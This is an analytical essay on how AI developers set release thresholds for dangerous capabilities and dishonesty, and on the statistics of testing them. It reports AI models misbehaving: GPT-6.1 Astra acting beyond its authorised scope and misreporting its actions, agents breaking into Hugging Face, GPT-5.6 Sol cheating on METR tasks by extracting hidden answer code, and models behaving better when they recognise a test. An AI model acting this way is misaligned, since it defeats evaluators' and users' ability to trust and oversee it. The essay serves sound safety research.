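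The last column is the same in every row. The total without the release is 5 in 10,000, so at the cutoff the release always adds 1 in 10,000, which is B/H. Two disasters count as twice as bad as one in these totals. The limit on marginal risk therefore stays fixed as long as B and H do, while the limit on the model's own risk changes depending on the rival.

A cutoff reached this way is not arbitrary, but it is comparative, so a new estimate of q or s can move it even when the model has not changed. Glass was partly right, because comparing two options justified a line that the scale of risk alone could not. But the comparison still produced a definite cutoff, which he had hoped to do without.

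### Rights and consent

All of this assumes that a benefit to some people can make up for a risk to others, which many people who reject consequentialism would deny. Norcross admits that his argument against thresholds is hard to use against them, because they judge acts by features that usually don't come in degrees, such as whether the act is a lie or the killing of an innocent person. Someone can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill one person to save five.

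The people who gain from an AI model may be its customers, while those who would die in a disaster may never have used it or agreed to the risk. If they have a right not to face serious danger without their consent, the developer may not be entitled to release the model even when p is below B/H. The formula also puts no limit on the risk that a large enough benefit can justify. If B were 100 instead of 1, the cutoff would rise to 1 in 100.

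The term s × q is open to a further objection. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare and is offered a job in a laboratory that works on it. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. The formula's reasoning gives George a strong case for accepting. Williams thought this left out people's special responsibility for their own actions. A developer could similarly hold that it would be responsible for a disaster caused by its own model in a way that it would not be for a rival's, and so refuse to count the rival's risk in its favour.

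A right against risk is harder to apply than a right against killing, however, because risk comes in degrees. Anyone who drives puts pedestrians in some danger without their consent. If the right ruled out every such risk, it would forbid driving, so its defenders have to say how much risk is too much, which is the threshold problem again. Asking for consent doesn't avoid the problem. A disaster such as an engineered epidemic could affect everybody, and no developer can get everybody's consent. A government might consent on behalf of its citizens, but it would first have to decide how much risk to accept.

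One could combine the two approaches by using rights to set a ceiling R on the risk and applying the formula below it. The cutoff would then be the lower of R and B/H + s × q. If R is 2 in 10,000, the ceiling makes no difference when s = 0, because the formula already gives 1 in 10,000. When s = 1, the ceiling lowers the cutoff from 6 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The ceiling is an absolute threshold, and in this example it matters only when a developer points to a rival to justify taking more risk. Its defenders would have to explain why R is 2 in 10,000 rather than 3 without referring to what the rival would do.

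## The cutoffs AI developers have set for capability and honesty

OpenAI and Anthropic state their thresholds as descriptions of something a model could do, or help a person do, and tie safeguards to those descriptions. They don't set a maximum probability of disaster, as the formula B/H + s × q would. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and the Critical level if it could open up "unprecedented new pathways". The company then needs a more specific description for each kind of danger.

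Developers give figures for how large a harm has to be before it counts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In August 2025, xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. By December, xAI (2025) had adopted the definition in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These figures define the size of the harm, but not how much a model can contribute to it before the contribution is too much. The Californian definition covers a model that will "materially contribute" to the harm, but doesn't give a number for "materially".

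### Help with weapons

OpenAI sorts biological and chemical risk into three tiers. A model belongs in Tier 1 if it gives people minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or only minor help to experts. It reaches Tier 2 if, compared with the tools of 2021, it can give "meaningful" help with known threats to novices, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches Tier 3 if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment.

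The first two tiers use different baselines: one is fixed at the tools available in 2021, and the other rises as more information appears online. A new model might offer a novice little more than a search engine does today but far more than anything available in 2021, so it would fit the descriptions of both Tier 1 and Tier 2. A cautious company would assign the higher tier, but the wording doesn't require it to.

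OpenAI gives no date for the baseline in its tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift" by removing "existing bottlenecks" to attacking on a larger scale. If "existing" means existing at the time of the test, the baseline changes over time. For example, if a model released in the spring removes the need for skilled people to search software for flaws, an equally capable model released in the autumn would remove no existing bottleneck, so a tester could put it in a lower tier.

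OpenAI's threshold for Tier 3 does not use a comparison. A model reaches this tier if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them without human intervention. It also reaches the tier if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. The tiers differ because uplift has to be measured against a baseline, and when a model does all the work itself, there is no human contribution to subtract.

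Even so, what counts as "well-defended" can change. If defenders fix the flaws that AI models find, the best-defended systems of 2028 may be harder to break into than those of 2026, and a model would then need more skill to reach the same tier.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, which concerns weapons that already exist, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic doesn't say what the help should be compared with, so contrastivists would call the claim incomplete. A model may help a student significantly compared with a library but hardly at all compared with a rival's model, and the wording fits either comparison.

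Anthropic's higher threshold is for new weapons whose effects could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. It imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist, from designing the weapon to releasing it. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline is fixed, but it includes GPT-4, while OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT. If both companies measured how much the same model helped the same people, Anthropic would find a smaller gain whenever the 2023 models could already provide part of that help.

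OpenAI's threshold uses the word "meaningful" and Anthropic's uses "significantly". The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' thresholds for biological risk all depend on words such as "significant". These words are open to dispute even when a developer names a baseline. If novices succeed at 10% of the steps towards a weapon with the tools of 2021 and at 14% with a new model, everyone can agree that the gain is 4 percentage points and still disagree about whether it is meaningful. The threshold for "significant" shifts with the context, like the threshold for Siscoe's example "long", so a developer can't find the cutoff by studying the word more closely.

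Meta and Amazon compared models with whatever else an attacker could use. Meta's 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack with catastrophic results, which it wouldn't if an attacker could get the same result with another tool. Amazon's 2025 framework based its thresholds on whether a model would give non-experts material help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide. Each release of a useful tool therefore raises the amount of help a later model must give to cross either company's thresholds.

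Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. In its 2025 framework, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks depended on whether the model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The word "add" implies a comparison with a world without the model, but does not specify a date for that world.

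### Doubling the pace of AI research

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

A dramatic speed-up means at least twice the normal rate of progress. Let r be the rate that Anthropic observes or expects. Let e be the rate it would have expected, and f the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant contributions from AI. The rate has to be at least double both of them, so the condition is

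r ≥ 2 × max(e, f).

Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

"Double" here means making two normal years' progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, the computing power used for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, so doubling the rate of progress means gaining 81 times in one year, not 18 times. Researchers who became twice as productive might not achieve this, because twice as much research work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

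According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the original wording from February 2026 described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April the company clarified that it meant progress in capabilities.

Most of this baseline is fixed. The figure f is a record from the past, and progress that depends heavily on AI can't raise it. But e is an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe once AI does a large part of the work. If e and f are both 1, the cutoff is 2. If Anthropic later raises e to 1.3 because it decides that its larger budget alone would have produced that rate, the cutoff rises to 2.6.

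Anthropic is concerned that faster research could produce better AI researchers, which would make research faster still. This explains why a speed-up matters, but not why the threshold is a factor of 2, since the same concern applies to a speed-up of 1.8 times. A 10% limit on deception has the same problem. Google DeepMind's 2025 level for accelerating AI research also compared progress with past rates, but it required progress to be "substantially" faster rather than twice as fast.

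### How MASK separates lying from error

A model that gives a false answer may be lying or may have the facts wrong. A test that only counts false answers mixes the two, so a model would seem more honest just by knowing more.

MASK, a benchmark for honesty, avoids this by separately recording what a model believes, what it says under pressure, and the true answer. Testers treat the model's answer under neutral conditions as its belief. For example, they might ask neutrally whether a certain politician committed fraud, then ask again after telling the model that it is the politician's press officer. If the model's answer changes from yes to no, it has contradicted its own belief.

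Suppose the true answer is yes. There are four possible results:

| Answer under neutral conditions | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest and correct |
| Yes | No | Dishonest |
| No | No | Honest but mistaken |
| No | Yes | Dishonest, though the statement is true |

In the last row, the model says something true that it doesn't believe. An accuracy test would mark this answer correct, but MASK counts it against the model. xAI observed in its 2025 frameworks that making models larger may improve their accuracy without making them more honest.

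The method relies on the neutral answer being sincere. If a model lied about the politician without pressure and repeated the lie as his press officer, its two answers would match and it would look honest. MASK therefore measures how far pressure moves a model from the answer it would otherwise give, which is an important part of honesty but not all of it.

### xAI's limits and their removal

In August 2025, xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark had to be below 1 in 2. The model also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in an internal test, which xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both limits are absolute thresholds because neither depends on how an earlier model or a rival performs.

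xAI gave no reason for either number. One could say for 1 in 2 that it is the point where lies start to outnumber everything else a model does on the test. But nobody would accept a colleague who lied on 45% of the occasions when lying was convenient, and it is hard to see why being in the minority makes the lies acceptable. The figure applies only to questions designed to tempt a model, so a 45% rate on MASK doesn't mean that users hear a lie in 45% of ordinary answers. The tempting situations may still be the ones that matter most to a company worried about losing control of a model.

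The first limit also leaves open whether evasions count, as in the invented conversations about business plans. A model that evades 60 of 100 questions, lies on 30 and tells the truth on 10 passes if evasions count and fails if they don't. If they count, a developer could meet the limit by making the model more evasive, without making it more willing to tell the truth.

The limit on restricted questions applies to behaviour too, though it concerns a dangerous capability. A model may know how to make a nerve agent and still pass, provided that its training and filters stop it from answering. And 1 in 20 is less strict than it sounds, because people can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one answer in 20 attempts would be

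1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks a question once will often block it again. But an attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the question.

The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes how xAI applied the honesty limit to Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI said the model's MASK results did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The essay points out that the limit had no exception for particular uses. Siscoe's principle partly supports xAI, since different jobs can tolerate different amounts of dishonesty. But a company that believes this can set separate limits in advance, and a limit doesn't constrain the company if it decides after seeing the results that the limit doesn't apply.

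*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also makes a more basic objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning a model with harmful aims of its own. If that is right, even a MASK limit of 1 in 1,000 would give little protection against the danger xAI adopted the benchmark to address.

Both limits were still in the December 2025 framework, where xAI repeated its plan to add more thresholds based on other tests. But in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) doesn't mention MASK and gives no numerical cutoff, so readers can no longer compare a published MASK score with a limit. xAI doesn't explain why it removed the numbers. It still lists deceiving users among the tendencies it measures, and it promises to release only models whose risks are "acceptable", with a margin of safety.

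### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI first applied its Critical level in September 2026, to a model called GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it. If suitably equipped, Astra could find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without step-by-step human guidance.

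That description sets an absolute threshold, because it doesn't compare Astra with an earlier model, a rival's model or the tools of some past year. Astra would have met it even if every competitor had released an equally capable model the week before. The threshold is defined by words such as "many" and "well-protected" rather than by a number. OpenAI could still release Astra with the stronger safeguards that the Critical level requires, and it described the ones it planned to use.

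OpenAI acted before it had a firm verdict. By 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it had paused one type of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Many research projects involving Astra or cyberattacks were also waiting for tougher security. Some of this was a response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But it also fits OpenAI's practice, described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. In those cases, OpenAI acts at a lower level of capability than the written threshold, and how much lower depends on how uncertain the testers are.

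A developer can replace an absolute threshold it has set. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines the High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in the fourth it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

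OpenAI's other decision, which concerned honesty, was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, before its planned October release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose its actions.

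The word "bar" suggests a fixed level, but the reports also compare the model with its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than the earlier one. In *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Kanchwala (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of scope and one of how it reported its actions. None of these reports gives a figure for the bar or explains how OpenAI set it.

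The outcome is consistent with either a fixed or a comparative standard. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predecessor misreported its work in 4% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra in 6%. The new model would fail both a fixed limit of 5% and a rule of "no worse than the predecessor". Only a result between 4% and 5% would have shown which rule OpenAI was using, because the model would then pass the fixed limit but fail the comparison. Outsiders can infer only that, if the limit was fixed and the predecessor met it before its own release, it lay between the two models' results.

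OpenAI may also have had no separate limit on deception and instead weighed it against the model's benefits. Jain told reporters that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The new model had improved in that it was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain saying that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If OpenAI weighed the two, a larger gain in persistence might have justified the same amount of misreporting. The cutoff would then change with the benefit, as B/H does.

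OpenAI meant the model for Codex, its coding tool, as well as for ChatGPT. This weakens xAI's excuse for Grok Code Fast 1. A programmer who hands a long task to an agent relies on its report of what it did, so dishonesty can matter as much in coding as in conversation.

### How the standards compare

The table classifies the main thresholds. If a developer compares a model with something undated, such as existing tools, the table lists the baseline as moving.

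| Developer | What it measures | Cutoff | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | "Meaningful", compared with the tools of 2021 | Fixed baseline |
| OpenAI | Help to small groups with cyberattacks | "Substantial", by removing existing bottlenecks | Moving baseline |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks without human guidance | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Absolute |
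| Anthropic | Help with existing chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help" | Comparative, baseline not named |
| Anthropic | Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Replaces a rare specialist, compared with the AI of 2023 | Fixed baseline |
| Anthropic | Pace of AI research | Twice the rate without significant AI contributions | Mostly fixed baseline |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Pace of AI research | Substantially faster than in the past | Fixed baseline |
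| Meta (2025) | Help with catastrophic attacks | "Uniquely enable" | Moving baseline |
| Amazon (2025) | Help to non-experts with weapons | Material help beyond public research and tools | Moving baseline |
| xAI, removed by June 2026 | Answers to restricted questions | Below 1 in 20 | Absolute |
| xAI, removed by June 2026 | Dishonesty on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | Absolute |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Scope and honest reporting | Not published | Unknown |

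For capability, the type of threshold mostly depends on the type of danger. Every threshold for the help a model gives people is comparative, while the one for attacks a model carries out alone is absolute. Developers define their weapons thresholds in words, and only Anthropic's threshold for AI research, where the company can measure part of its own progress, includes numbers.

Developers treat honesty differently. The only numerical limit on it in the table was absolute, and xAI has removed it. OpenAI treats deception as a skill in its tiers for loss of control, which are mostly exploratory. A model moves up the tiers as it gets better at evading detection, however rarely it tries to. Anthropic expects a developer whose models could carry out serious sabotage to make a strong argument that they won't. The argument may include evidence that the models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate,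 or sabotage users". Read literally, "lack" is close to Siscoe's perfect honesty, but Anthropic asks for this as one of several kinds of evidence and sets no rate of such behavior at which a model fails. Honesty is also one of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, its public guide to how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the guide.

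There is some reason for the difference. A novice can make some progress towards a weapon without a model, so a developer can measure how much the model adds. For honesty, the baseline without the model is zero, so the same subtraction just gives the model's own rate of deception. To make a useful comparison, the developer has to choose another agent, such as an earlier model or a human adviser, and defend that choice. A fixed limit avoids this choice, but the developer then has to defend a number, and xAI never defended its own.

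This doesn't explain why OpenAI published its standard for cyberattacks but not the one that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. Anyone can read the definition of Critical and argue about whether Astra meets it. But if OpenAI releases a later model that misreports its work as often as Astra did, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the company has lowered its standard.

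## Whether testing can show that an AI meets a fixed level

A published limit on misreporting helps outsiders only if testers can tell whether a model meets it. One argument for comparative standards is that testers often can't. On this view, nobody can measure how often a model will deceive people in real use or how likely it is to cause a disaster, but anyone can give two models the same test and see which does better. The strength of this argument depends on how rare the failure is and whether the test misjudges both models in the same way.

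### Limits on risk in older industries

Regulators of older technologies set fixed limits, some of them extremely low. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) used examples like these to argue that AI companies should also state the highest probability they will accept for a harm of a given size. At the time, no company appeared to have a clear limit of this kind.

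Their main reason was that a limit on risk applies directly to what society cares about, whereas a capability is only one cause of harm. A capable model may do little damage if attackers can't access it. A limit on risk also lets a company use one unit, such as expected deaths, for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise it might accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. And a company that has set its limit in advance will find it harder to decide that an estimate is acceptable after seeing it.

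The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody has a good understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about the attackers. A company that wants to release a model can also use the uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended using limits on risk to inform decisions but not to determine them. A company would use its limit to work out which capabilities are too dangerous, and then test for those.

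The older industries don't agree on an acceptable level of risk either. The yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries.

Engineers cannot check the aviation limit by waiting for accidents, because it allows one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. They can instead work backwards from an accident to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if three independent parts fail in the same hour, and each part fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance of a crash is then 1 in a billion per hour, and engineers only have to measure failure rates of 1 in 1,000 to calculate it. But if a single electrical fault disables all three parts once in a million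 hours, the true risk is about 1,000 times the limit.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI. It first calculates the expected harm from cyberattacks in a world without AI, using much the same method as Anterola and colleagues. Experts then estimate how each figure in the calculation would change if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

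To check their reviewing process, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities that a security expert was due to review, and he objected to all three. That suggests experts can catch large mistakes about cyberattacks, where they have past cases to go by, but it doesn't show that the original estimates were accurate. The researchers also warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when much of it comes from rare, enormous losses, which are what limits on catastrophic risk are meant to prevent.

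### How many trials a limit needs

Testers can measure some failure rates directly. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate r, and testers run n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small r, the solution is close to

r = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the testers would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

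| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Time if each trial takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

The last column assumes that the trials run one after another. Testers can run many copies of a model at once, which makes a limit of 0.1% practical to test. Even a limit of 1 in a million may be practical for short questions that a computer can mark, but it is not practical for experiments on human volunteers. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so testers then need more trials to show that the model meets a 0.1% limit.

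It takes far fewer trials to show that a model breaks a limit than to show that it meets one. If a model lies once in 1,000 trials, it almost certainly doesn't meet a limit of one lie per million trials, because a model within that limit would have at most a 0.1% chance of lying at all in 1,000 trials.

The bound assumes independent trials, but answers to similar questions aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that answers to different wordings of one question were so alike that they increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. With a threefold increase, 3,000 trials without a failure would count as only about 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 0.3%.

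Some limits apply to quantities that testers can't observe as rates. The cutoff B/H, derived earlier by weighing the benefit of a release against a possible disaster, limits the probability of disaster from one release. A developer releases a model only once, so it has to calculate that probability from smaller estimates, as aircraft engineers do.

### When an AI model marks the answers

People can't read three million answers, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to test a fixed limit with a judge that makes mistakes. Let α be the limit on the true failure rate, let t be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and let f be the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If a model is exactly at the limit, the judge will flag a share

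f + (t − f) × α

of its answers.

If a model is allowed to fail on at most 1% of its answers, a tester can work out how many flags to expect from a model exactly at that limit. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers will flag 2.88% of that model's answers, and more than two-thirds of those flags will be false alarms. But if the judge's false-alarm rate is really 3%, it will flag 3% of the answers from a model that never fails, and a tester who rejects models with more than 2.88% of their answers flagged will reject that model.

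Feng and colleagues estimate t and f from a small set of answers that people have marked. They make the cutoff stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates, which keeps the chance of passing an unsafe model below a chosen level. Testers can therefore apply a fixed limit even with a fallible judge, but low limits require a lot of human marking. If a model fails 1% of the time, 100 answers will contain about one failure, far too few to show how many failures the judge misses.

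### Measuring a difference

Now suppose that testers give 1,000 items to each of two models, such as the ones from the earlier example that deceived on 12% and 9%. The 95% interval for the first model is about 10% to 14%, and for the second about 7.2% to 10.8%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88/1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91/1,000) ≈ 0.0137,

or 1.37 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.7, so the difference is 3 points with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 5.7.

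The second model is probably more honest on this test, but its lead could be anywhere from very small to almost twice the measured difference. Random error affects both models' rates, so the difference between them is less certain than either rate alone.

The calculation assumes that each model gets its own random set of items. If both answer the same items, some of the uncertainty cancels, because a set that happens to prompt more deception raises both rates. Suppose both models deceive on 80 of the items, only the first on another 40, and only the second on another 10. Their rates are still 12% and 9%, but the interval for the difference narrows to between 1.6 and 4.4 points.

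A judge's mistakes can cancel in a similar way. The judge that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers would report 12.56% and 9.92% for these models, a difference of 2.64 points. If its false-alarm rate is really 3%, the difference falls only to 2.61 points, although the same one-point error was enough to fail a perfect model under a fixed limit of 1%. The measured difference is smaller than the true 3 points because the failures that the judge misses don't cancel completely.

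Kaplan argues on these grounds that a judge can detect a change in a model more capable than itself, as long as the judge makes the same mistakes before and after. This argument is strong for two versions of one model but weaker for models from different companies, which may write in different styles. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the first model's acceptable answers but 5% of the second's, it will flag 12.56% of the first model's answers overall and 12.65% of the second's, so the second model will look slightly worse even though it is more honest.

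### Where a comparison gives no answer

Comparing two models doesn't reduce the number of trials needed when failures are rare. By Kaplan's calculation, a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Testing the better model against a fixed limit of 0.9% takes roughly 2,300 replies from that model alone. If two models each complete 3,000 trials without a failure, each could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, and the test can't rank them.

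A comparison may also miss a large change because of the settings testers chose. Kaplan gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, extra training on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. He measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence it didn't need. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its score was within 3 percentage points of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning turned off, it scored 30 points worse than that version. Each comparison used the same questions and settings for both versions, but a tester who ran only the first would have concluded that the harmful advice had almost no effect.

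This was partly because reasoning pushed both versions towards the top of the scale, where scores can't differ much. Kaplan thinks this explains only some of the gap. A company that turns reasoning off to save money would therefore need a separate test.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift is by definition a comparison, so a trial of uplift should show what comparative testing can achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

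Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard test would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

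After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. The interval is consistent both with no help and with more than a doubling, the cutoff that Anthropic registered for its own trials. The trial therefore couldn't have shown which side of that cutoff the models were on.

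The same data show more clearly whether the models meet a fixed level. Four successes among 77 people put the success rate with AI between about 2% and 13%. The models would therefore have clearly passed a rule that no more than 20% of novices may complete these tasks with a model's help. The models also can't have added more successes than there were, so they probably raised the success rate by no more than 13 percentage points, whatever the novices would have achieved alone.

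However, this applies only to the conditions of the trial. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that advanced models could do.

### A danger with no baseline

Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the right measure when AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They would state the added risk as an amount, not a percentage, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. They distinguish these cases from dangers that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control and causing harm on its own. Murray and colleagues likewise note that there is no baseline without AI for loss-of-control scenarios.

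If the baseline risk b is zero, the rule "no more than x above the baseline" becomes

s − 0 ≤ x,

which is simply a limit of x on the risk s. A ratio rule does even worse. "No more than twice the risk without AI" means no more than twice zero, so it would forbid any model that carried the slightest risk.

Developers could compare the new model with an earlier one, but this would show only how much the new model adds to the risk the earlier one already posed. So for loss of control, a comparison with the world before AI can't replace an estimate of the absolute risk, and that estimate has to come mostly from experts' judgement.

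### Three results for one model

Even an ordinary capability score can become unreadable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

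| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a regulator had banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been allowed under the first estimate and banned under the other two. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

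Comparing the model with others on the same scores would have been no more reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, METR nonetheless thought the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones at software and research, so it didn't believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This comparison supports that conclusion only if the best existing models also fall short of the threshold, which is a claim about a fixed level.

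METR had reasoned in much the same way about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already judged that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain dangers, and it classed the new model as one of them. The comparison let METR apply its earlier judgment to the new model, but METR had to reach that first judgment by other means.

### Models that recognise a test

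A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a clue correlated with being tested, even if the clue doesn't identify the test for certain. A model that deceives only when it sees no such clue gives the same answers in a test as a model that never deceives, so more trials of the same sort can't separate them. After 3,000 trials without a lie, testers can say the model probably lies less than 0.1% of the time under test conditions, but its rate elsewhere could be much higher.

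Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. They cite evidence that awareness of being tested grows with model size. They also gave four open models questions from MASK, the honesty benchmark, and looked for signs in the replies that a model thought it was being tested. Such signs, mostly weak or ambiguous, appeared in 0.17% of one model's replies and 6.10% of another's. The rate for Olmo3-32B, the highest of the four, had been 0.9% before its later stages of training.

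These differences can make one model look more honest than another when both deceive users equally often. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models each deceive real users 12% of the time, and that neither deceives anyone when it recognises a test. If the older model never recognises a test and the newer one recognises a quarter of them, the older model will deceive testers 12% of the time and the newer one 9%.

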